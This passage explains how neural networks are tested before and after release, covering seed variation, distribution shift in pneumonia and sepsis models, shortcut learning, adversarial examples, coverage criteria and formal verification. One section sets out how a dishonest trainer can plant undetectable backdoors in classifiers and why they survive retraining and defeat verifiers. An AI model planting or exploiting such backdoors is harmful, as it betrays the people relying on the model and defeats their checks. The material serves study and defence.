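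The number of runs needed depends on what the team wants to detect. Ten runs give a fair idea of ordinary variation, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Detecting rare training failures takes more. If one run in ten fails, a team that does three runs will see no failures 73% of the time, and it needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Few teams can afford to train a large language model 29 times, but any team can avoid drawing conclusions from differences smaller than the variation between seeds.

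If the networks' stress scores differ, the team can ship the network with the best score. The team then needs new stress examples to measure how good that network is, since its score may be partly due to luck.

To fix a failure, the team should collect more inputs of the kind that failed, train on some of them, and keep the rest for testing. If the classifier misreads snowy signs, testing it on new photographs from other snowy streets can show whether the repair works beyond the training images. The team should also compare the old and new networks image by image, and keep the old failures as a permanent check that known problems have not returned.

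The final score should come from a fresh test set and from the exact network that the team will ship. With 50,000 labelled images in reserve, the team could use 10,000 for each of five release candidates. If each test uses a 99% confidence bound, the total risk that an unsafe candidate passes by luck is at most 5%. If a candidate fails, its 10,000 test images can go into the training data for the next one.

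## Why can a network pass its test and fail in use?

Even if a team keeps its test set clean, labels it correctly and uses it only once, the network can do much worse on inputs that differ from those in the test. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. Houben and colleagues list changes in weather, cameras, hospital imaging protocols and how often each class appears. They also list special events, such as a carnival, that may be missing from an autonomous vehicle's training data.

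### The same network with a different mix of inputs

The error rate in use is a weighted sum over the conditions in which the network operates:

*E* = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *w<sub>c</sub>* *e<sub>c</sub>*

Here *w<sub>c</sub>* is the share of inputs from condition *c*, and *e<sub>c</sub>* is the network's error rate in that condition. The table applies the formula to invented figures for a sign classifier.

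| Condition | Error rate | Share in the test | Share in a northern winter | Share in a southern summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.5% | 93% | 60% | 97% |
| Clear night | 3% | 6% | 30% | 3% |
| Snow | 40% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Overall error rate | | 1.0% | 5.2% | 0.6% |

The network makes five times as many errors in the northern winter as in the test, although its weights and its error rate in each condition are the same. A team that knows these error rates can predict the 5.2% before sending any cars north, but it cannot do this for conditions missing from the test. If 5% of the signs in use were temporary roadworks signs and the test had none, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

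The error rate within a condition can also change, because the same input can require a different answer. Suppose a network trained in Britain reports speed limits in kilometres per hour. It learns that a round sign with "50" on it means 80, because British limits are in miles per hour. In France the same sign means 50. The network would give the wrong limit for every such sign there, and a program that detects unfamiliar images would not flag any of them.

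### Pneumonia detection at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how well networks perform at hospitals they were not trained on. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on X-rays from other patients at those two hospitals and from the Indiana hospitals.

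They measured the network's performance by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
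| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The network trained on both hospitals was hardly better than the networks trained on one at telling a sick patient from a healthy one in the same hospital, although it seems to be by far the best. When Zech and colleagues scored it on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as for the single-hospital networks.

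The high pooled score came mostly from comparing patients across hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and eight in ten of the other X-rays came from NIH. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, had an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most individual regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

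To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
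| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the test score rose and the score in Indiana fell. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% intervals there are about ±0.09.

In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana. Pooling the data may have produced a better network, but it would have been a mistake to expect an AUC of 0.931 elsewhere. When the researchers set the threshold to catch nearly all the pneumonia cases in Indiana, the network also flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia.

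Other differences between the hospitals may have contributed. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so similar X-rays could have different labels at different hospitals.

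### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

A network that uses the hospital to predict pneumonia has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but may not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference for the idea. Training reduces error on the collected examples using any cue that helps, and a held-out test from the same collection contains the same cue. If a cue matches the label 95% of the time, a network that uses only that cue scores 95% on the test. It scores 50% where the cue is uninformative and 5% where the relationship is reversed.

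*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) uses hair colour to illustrate two kinds of failure. A network trained only on people with black hair was less confident about people with grey hair. When hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data and the test data reversed that correlation, the network's answers also reversed.

Later work suggests that the problem persists and that choosing models by their validation accuracy can reinforce it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that networks tuned this way on data with known shortcuts came to depend on those shortcuts. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. When the cue was simple, such as the strength of a watermark, the networks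 used almost nothing else. They often memorized the training examples where the cue was misleading and classified all of them correctly, so a check on the training data would not have exposed the shortcut.

Researchers have had some success in reducing networks' reliance on shortcuts. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that small changes to an input are more likely to alter a trained network's answer if the network memorized that example than if it used the shortcut. Researchers can use this difference to find exceptions to the shortcut without labeling them by hand, then give them more weight in training. On Waterbirds, a standard test in which the background usually indicates the type of bird, this method raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were used.

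Correcting a network's reliance on a shortcut can also lower its score on ordinary examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two image-and-text models on data with a growing share of examples that contained misleading cues. The models improved on kinds of misleading cue they had not seen in training but got worse on ordinary examples, so a team that looked only at the ordinary score would have rejected the change.

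A shortcut can be hard to find when it divides a class into unlabelled groups. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues called this hidden stratification in a 2019 paper on medical imaging. Zech and colleagues describe an example involving pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax therefore show a tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube. If it finds 95% of the cases with a tube and 50% of those without, and 80% of the test cases have one, it finds 86% overall. But patients who have just arrived in the emergency department do not have a tube yet, so it would miss half of the cases that doctors most need it to find.

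Testing at other hospitals might not reveal that a model relies on chest tubes, because doctors everywhere use them. Zech and colleagues warn that a model that exploits common medical practice may work equally well at every site and still have little clinical value.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Something similar seems to have happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic's widely used medical records software. The model regularly calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Its first version was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. This is much simpler than a deep network, so the evaluation problem is not limited to complex models.

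Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Counting a score of 6 or higher as an alert, the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

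The result also held outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65.

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined the right answer differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic's figure could therefore have been correct as a measure of how well the tool predicted billing codes for sepsis, which was not what doctors needed to know.

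Timing mattered even more. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults. The researchers calculated how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without:

| Predictions included | Sepsis patient ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
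| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The researchers think such data gave the model access to the doctors' suspicions. Without this information, the model did little better than chance, so its predictions could rarely have given the doctors new information.

### The updated model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after it was installed. For each health system, they found the threshold at which the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

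| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Threshold for 60% detection | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 38.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44.2% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 71.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60.3% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the first at all four. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it does not seem to depend on doctors' suspicions as the first version did.

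The thresholds show why each hospital needs its own test. Michigan would have detected fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases using Emory's threshold of 37. The AUC was higher where more cases began in the emergency department, which fits earlier evidence that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops later in a hospital stay. But with only four health systems, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

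These figures also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. This excluded 30.1% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model detected about 42% of the cases there instead of 60%.

What a study counts as one prediction can matter as much as which hospital it uses. Most studies keep only a patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but staff receive each score separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues evaluated the new version both ways on 31,951 hospital stays in their preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction. A nurse deciding whether to act on an alert needs the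 per-prediction figures.

### Does the ordinary score predict the score elsewhere?

These cases might suggest that an ordinary test score is useless outside the conditions of the test, but large comparisons of image classifiers have often found the opposite. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 trained models (this is a different Miller from the one who wrote about error bars). They plotted each model's accuracy on the ordinary test against its accuracy on a shifted one. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line:

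Φ<sup>−1</sup>(shifted accuracy) = *a* + *b* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(ordinary accuracy)

Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, which spreads out values close to 100%. In Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the best network lost 2.9 points on the new pictures and one of the weakest lost 12.5, but both dropped by about 0.45 on the converted scale. Another network that scored 95% on the old test should therefore score about 88% on the new one.

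Miller and colleagues also used WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. In one, models classify satellite images taken several years after the training images, and their score is their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. In another, models identify animals photographed by cameras in new places. The table shows how closely the models' scores fit a line, with an *R*² of 1 meaning an exact fit.

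| Shift | *R*² |
|---|---|
| New version of CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| New version of ImageNet | 0.996 |
| Later satellite images, worst region | 0.984 |
| Animals at new camera locations, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Animals at new camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Changing model size, training length or the amount of training data moved the models along the line relating their ordinary scores to their scores under the shift, but not off it. When such a line exists, a team that raises the ordinary score can expect a higher score under the shift too. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already found that careful ordinary training did as well as special methods for unfamiliar conditions across seven datasets.

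But the line predicts the new score only if somebody has already tested other models under the same shift. It also failed for a medical task in WILDS, in which models look for tumours in tissue from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Random seeds do not fully explain this spread, which remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each model. Stronger variation in the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

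Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that higher ordinary accuracy sometimes went with lower accuracy under shift. They add that many studies could not have noticed this because those studies selected models by ordinary accuracy and so discarded the ones that did best under shift.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy in use negative. To fit a wrongly labelled picture, a network has to use some irrelevant detail that distinguishes it from similar pictures, which may do little harm until those details change.

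Methods that estimate accuracy under a shift without new labels have a related weakness. According to *ODP-Bench* (2025), current methods fail when strong misleading cues define the subgroups, but not when the subgroups are ordinary categories. Both the line and these methods are therefore least dependable when a network may have learned a shortcut, and a team often does not know whether the network has learned one.

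### What a team can test before release

The simplest check is to score each site and subgroup separately. This would have exposed the weakness in the pooled pneumonia network without any data from Indiana, since its AUC was 0.931 overall but no higher than 0.805 at either hospital. The team can also test a trivial model given only the site, the camera or the department. If that model scores well, the network may be using the same information. Such cues can exist even within one hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards with 100% accuracy, partly because the two used scanners from different manufacturers.

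The team should also keep some sites out of training altogether and test on them. The sample size for this test is the number of sites, not the number of images. If a network works at five hospitals chosen at random, the 95% upper bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 45%. It would have to work at 59 hospitals in a row to bring the bound below 5%.

Testing a network on later data can show whether its performance is already declining. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) examined a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single institution. The network's AUC was 0.76 on images from February 2020 to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set that ran until January 2022. The two periods overlap, so the passage of time may not be the only cause of the drop.

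Finally, the team can run the network on live data without showing anyone its outputs. The network then receives cases in the same proportions as in real use, with only the information available at the time, and cannot influence anyone's decisions.

### What only monitoring can show

No test before release can include a scanner that a hospital has not bought yet or a disease that has not appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence in PET*, Sitek, Ahn and colleagues (2021) concluded that, because of underspecification, surveillance after release matters more for deep learning than for conventional products. Several of them worked for makers of medical scanners.

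Some monitoring is easy to automate. A program can track the brightness of the images or the share of patients from each department, and warn the team when these change. But it would not detect a change in the right answer for familiar inputs, as with the French speed limits. Somebody has to keep checking a sample of the outputs to catch that. If the error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the team would need to check about 900 images for an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 100 images a week, this would take nine weeks, during which the network would be making twice as many errors as before.

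A system in use can also change the data used to judge it. The definition of sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study includes orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the patient becomes more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert looks more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new model arrived, which suggests that the effect was small, but they note that the problem has no standard solution. An alert can also look like a false alarm if it leads to early treatment that stops an infection from becoming sepsis.

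## Can chosen test inputs or mathematical proof find what random tests miss?

A failure that affects one input in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in a random test of 10,000 inputs. Testers can look for such failures by choosing inputs deliberately, and for some networks they can prove that no input in a given region causes one. Neither method estimates how often the network will fail in use.

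### Failures close to correct answers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that image classifiers can fail on pictures that look almost identical to ones they classify correctly. Pictures altered slightly to cause such errors are called adversarial examples.

To find adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues reversed the usual training procedure by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels. They looked for the change *r* that minimizes

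*c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

Here *x* is the original image and *l* is a wrong label. The loss is small when the network gives that label, and the constant *c* sets how strongly the search avoids large changes.

The table shows the results for three small networks that read handwritten digits. Networks A and B learned from the same 30,000 digits but had different numbers of units. Network C had the same design as A but learned from a different 30,000 digits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

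| Change to the test digits | Typical change per pixel | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Chosen to fool A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Chosen to fool A, then enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

Random noise added almost no errors, while chosen changes of about the same size made network A give wrong answers every time. The changes chosen for A also caused errors in networks B and C more often than noise did, so a team cannot rely on retraining to remove these failures, even with new data.

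These results are consistent with A's test error of 2%. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie near almost every test image but are so improbable that they rarely or never appear in a test set. They did not know how often such inputs occur. People who send spam or apply for loans have a reason to look for them, and the confidence bound from a random test does not cover inputs chosen that way.

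### Faults that no practical test can find

Whoever trains a network can also put a rare failure into it deliberately. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company delivers a network with a hidden fault, or backdoor, that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by altering it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

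"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, letting anyone with a secret key change the output by slightly altering the input. Even a tester who can run both the original network and the altered one cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. A search is feasible here if its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The altered network therefore does about as well as the original on a held-out test. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security.

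This theorem covers testers who can only run the network. A tester who can also read the weights might find the fault. Under other cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for two simple kinds of network, even having the weights and the training data would not help. One has a single layer of hidden units, so it is far simpler than the networks in most current products.

The theorem also requires a dishonest trainer, so it does not imply that ordinary training produces such faults by accident. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can influence the network only through the labels of its training examples cannot give a backdoor this kind of protection. A defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger could learn to recognize it.

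A bank may be able to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each application before the network processes it can cancel the applicant's small alterations, but the bank has to know roughly how large they are. Further training is less dependable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of their backdoors survive it. The bank could also demand proof that the company trained the network correctly, but producing that proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself.

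### Does activating more neurons find more failures?

Most rare failures are accidental, and testers can try to reach them by making their tests more varied. Code coverage is no guide to variety, because a single input can run all of a network's code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that in most of the systems they tested, a random input that did so activated fewer than 10% of the neurons (the units of the network). They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead:

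neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

Neuron coverage depends on the threshold *t*. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a six-neuron network has 67% coverage when *t* is 0 and 17% when *t* is 0.75.

DeepXplore, a program by Pei and colleagues, takes an unlabelled image and several networks trained for the same task. It adjusts the image step by step to make the networks disagree and to activate neurons that earlier tests did not. If only one answer is acceptable, a disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, even without a label. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks, about one per second on a laptop. It cannot find mistakes that all the networks share, which is a serious gap because image classifiers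 have many mistakes in common.

DeepXplore searched for disagreements as well as high neuron coverage, so its success does not show that coverage is useful. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) concluded from preliminary experiments that earlier work had probably found faults because it searched for errors, rather than because it reached high coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for finding adversarial examples, added a term that rewards more varied neuron activity, and generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. Of 64 comparisons between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. The experiment is good evidence against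 using neuron coverage as a goal when generating adversarial tests. It is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, where a test set with very low coverage might still miss something important.

Neuron coverage also doesn't measure which neurons have been active together. Pei and colleagues illustrate the need for better tests with a network that mistakes a clown for a car because its neurons for "nose" and "red" are active at the same time. But a photograph of a pale face and another of a red car would cover both neurons without testing the network on a red nose.

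*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes many criteria that researchers have proposed since then, including some for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. More complex criteria can have their own problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one called NLC, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

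NLC's designers proposed counting a test only if it raises the NLC value. The result then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found that reordering them could lower it by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

### Testing without the right answer

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between a network's outputs on related inputs. For example, slightly darkening a photograph of a road should hardly change the steering angle, so a tester who sees a large change knows something is wrong without knowing the ideal angle. Pei and colleagues found that one driving network correctly steered left on a photograph but steered right, into a guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, the program DeepTest checks steering networks this way, and another, DeepRoad, uses an image-generating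 network to add rain or snow to road images.

A computer can create and check the altered images, so a team can test far more of them than it could label. If the team starts from a random sample of photographs, it can calculate a confidence bound on how often the network breaks the relation. But a network can pass the test by making the same mistake in both pictures, such as steering into the guard rail. The relation must also suit the task. Mirroring an image of a road should reverse the steering angle, while mirroring an image of a "turn left" sign should change the label.

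### Searching for failures directly

Search-based testing treats finding a failure as an optimization problem. For the sign classifier, the search could minimize the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. It would vary the sign's angle, brightness and snow cover, keeping changes that reduce the margin. When the margin falls below zero, the classifier has misread the sign. Engineers also use this approach to look for crashes in driving simulators.

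A search can work even if the tester cannot see inside the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SobolBox, a competing program that spreads its first test points evenly over the permitted inputs. It then searches around the points with the most extreme outputs, because its designer expects failures to be most likely there.

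The share of failures in a search measures how well the search finds them, not how often the network fails in ordinary use. Suppose the sign classifier fails only on snowy signs photographed at a steep angle against a low sun, a combination that occurs once in a million photographs. A search that soon finds this combination might produce 4,000 failures in 10,000 attempts, all with the same cause. A better search would produce a share even higher than 40% from the same network.

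To estimate the failure rate, the team would have to weight each failure by how often such an input occurs in use, as it did with the extra photographs of snowy signs. Nobody knows that frequency for an individual altered picture. An unsuccessful search does not bound the failure rate either, because another search might have succeeded. One realistic failure would still disprove a claim that the network never fails.

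### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification can prove that a network never fails within a stated region of inputs. Consider a tiny network that compares two sensors, with readings *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 1. Its two neurons compute

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>)

and its output is *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>. The function max(0, *z*), which replaces negative numbers with zero, has the name ReLU and is very common in neural networks.

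Suppose that *x*<sub>1</sub> is between 0.4 and 0.6, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is then at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so *h*<sub>1</sub> is between 0.1 and 0.5. The opposite difference, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, is negative, so *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0. So the output is between 0.1 and 0.5 for every pair of readings in the region, including the infinitely many that would never be tested.

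Interval bounds are less precise over larger regions. If both readings can be anywhere from 0 to 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, and adding these intervals puts *y* between 0 and 2. The network meets a requirement that *y* never exceed 1.5, but these bounds are too loose to prove it. For *y* to reach 2, each reading would have to be larger than the other, which is impossible. The interval method does not rule this out because it bounds each neuron separately.

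Splitting the region into two cases solves the problem. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least as large as *x*<sub>2</sub>, then *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0 and *y* is at most 1. Otherwise *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and *y* is also at most 1. But every additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

### Collision-avoidance networks

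In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied formal verification to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Developers had replaced the system's table of advice, which took up more than 2 gigabytes, with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

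Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if these had been chosen at random and none had failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been 2 per million encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out certain errors completely.

The Reluplex program looks for an input that violates a stated property, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when simpler steps fail. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the range of possible values for each of the others often left only one case. The table summarizes the results.

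| Property | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| Keeps the score for "clear of conflict" below a limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Never gives "clear of conflict" the worst score in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
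| Gives consistent advice in a particular region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved | 89 hours |
| After "weak left", with a large vertical separation, advises only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Reached the time limit |

Random testing cannot give results like the proofs for an intruder directly ahead, but simulation had already revealed the inconsistency after "weak left". The developers planned to correct it by retraining, and the new network would need its own proofs.

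### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Researchers have nevertheless made verifiers much more capable. The 2026 neural network verification competition had 13 tools from 11 teams and 3,618 problems in 30 groups, with each problem combining a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams the year before.

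| Group of problems | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Vision, with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | Classifying images | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
| cGAN | Generating images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 |

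The organizers chose these networks, and a tool may run out of time before giving an answer. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to check. A large image generator with five variable inputs can be easier to check than a smaller classifier in which thousands of pixels can change.

Even VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, is small by current standards. The language model in the Greek experiments has about 35 billion parameters, roughly 250 times as many. For larger networks, two of the tools can fall back on a method that offers only a probabilistic guarantee, which loses the main advantage of a proof.

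Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a theoretical obstacle. If a training method always produced networks without adversarial examples, and somebody could plant an undetectable backdoor in those networks, then no efficient program could distinguish a safe network from one with an adversarial example near every input. A verifier that could always prove safety quickly could tell them apart, so it could not exist.

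The verifier can also be wrong. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance. They can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, wrote most of the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months. An engineer who wanted to use vibecheck's proofs to certify an aircraft would need evidence beyond its high placing that the tool is sound.

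Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers produce proofs for exact arithmetic, but computers round each result, so a network may not behave as proved when an output is very close to a limit. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules on such borderline cases but acknowledge they could not remove the problem.

### Does the proof cover the right inputs and the right property?

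For ACAS Xu, engineers can write a formula for a dangerous situation using distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can write one that covers all photographs of stop signs. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore usually check local robustness, meaning that the label given to a particular photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount δ. If the network misclassifies the original photograph, a proof of local robustness only shows that it gives the same wrong label to every image within those limits.

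Such a region also omits many ordinary changes. If a slight camera movement shifts the edge between a black and a white area by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1. A person would hardly notice the difference, but it is far outside a region that allows each pixel to change by at most 0.01.

A proof about one input does not apply to others. Katz and colleagues checked one of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, around five arbitrary inputs. Near one, the advice could change when each input value varied by up to 0.05. Near another, they proved that the advice could not change even when each value varied by up to 0.1. The proof took about four hours.

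A team has to combine proof with random sampling to draw a conclusion about photographs in general. Suppose a verifier shows that the sign classifier is correct and locally robust on 9,000 of 10,000 random photographs. The exact 95% interval for the share of all photographs in use that would pass the same check is about 89.4% to 90.6%. This interval no longer applies if the input distribution changes, although the proofs for individual photographs remain valid.

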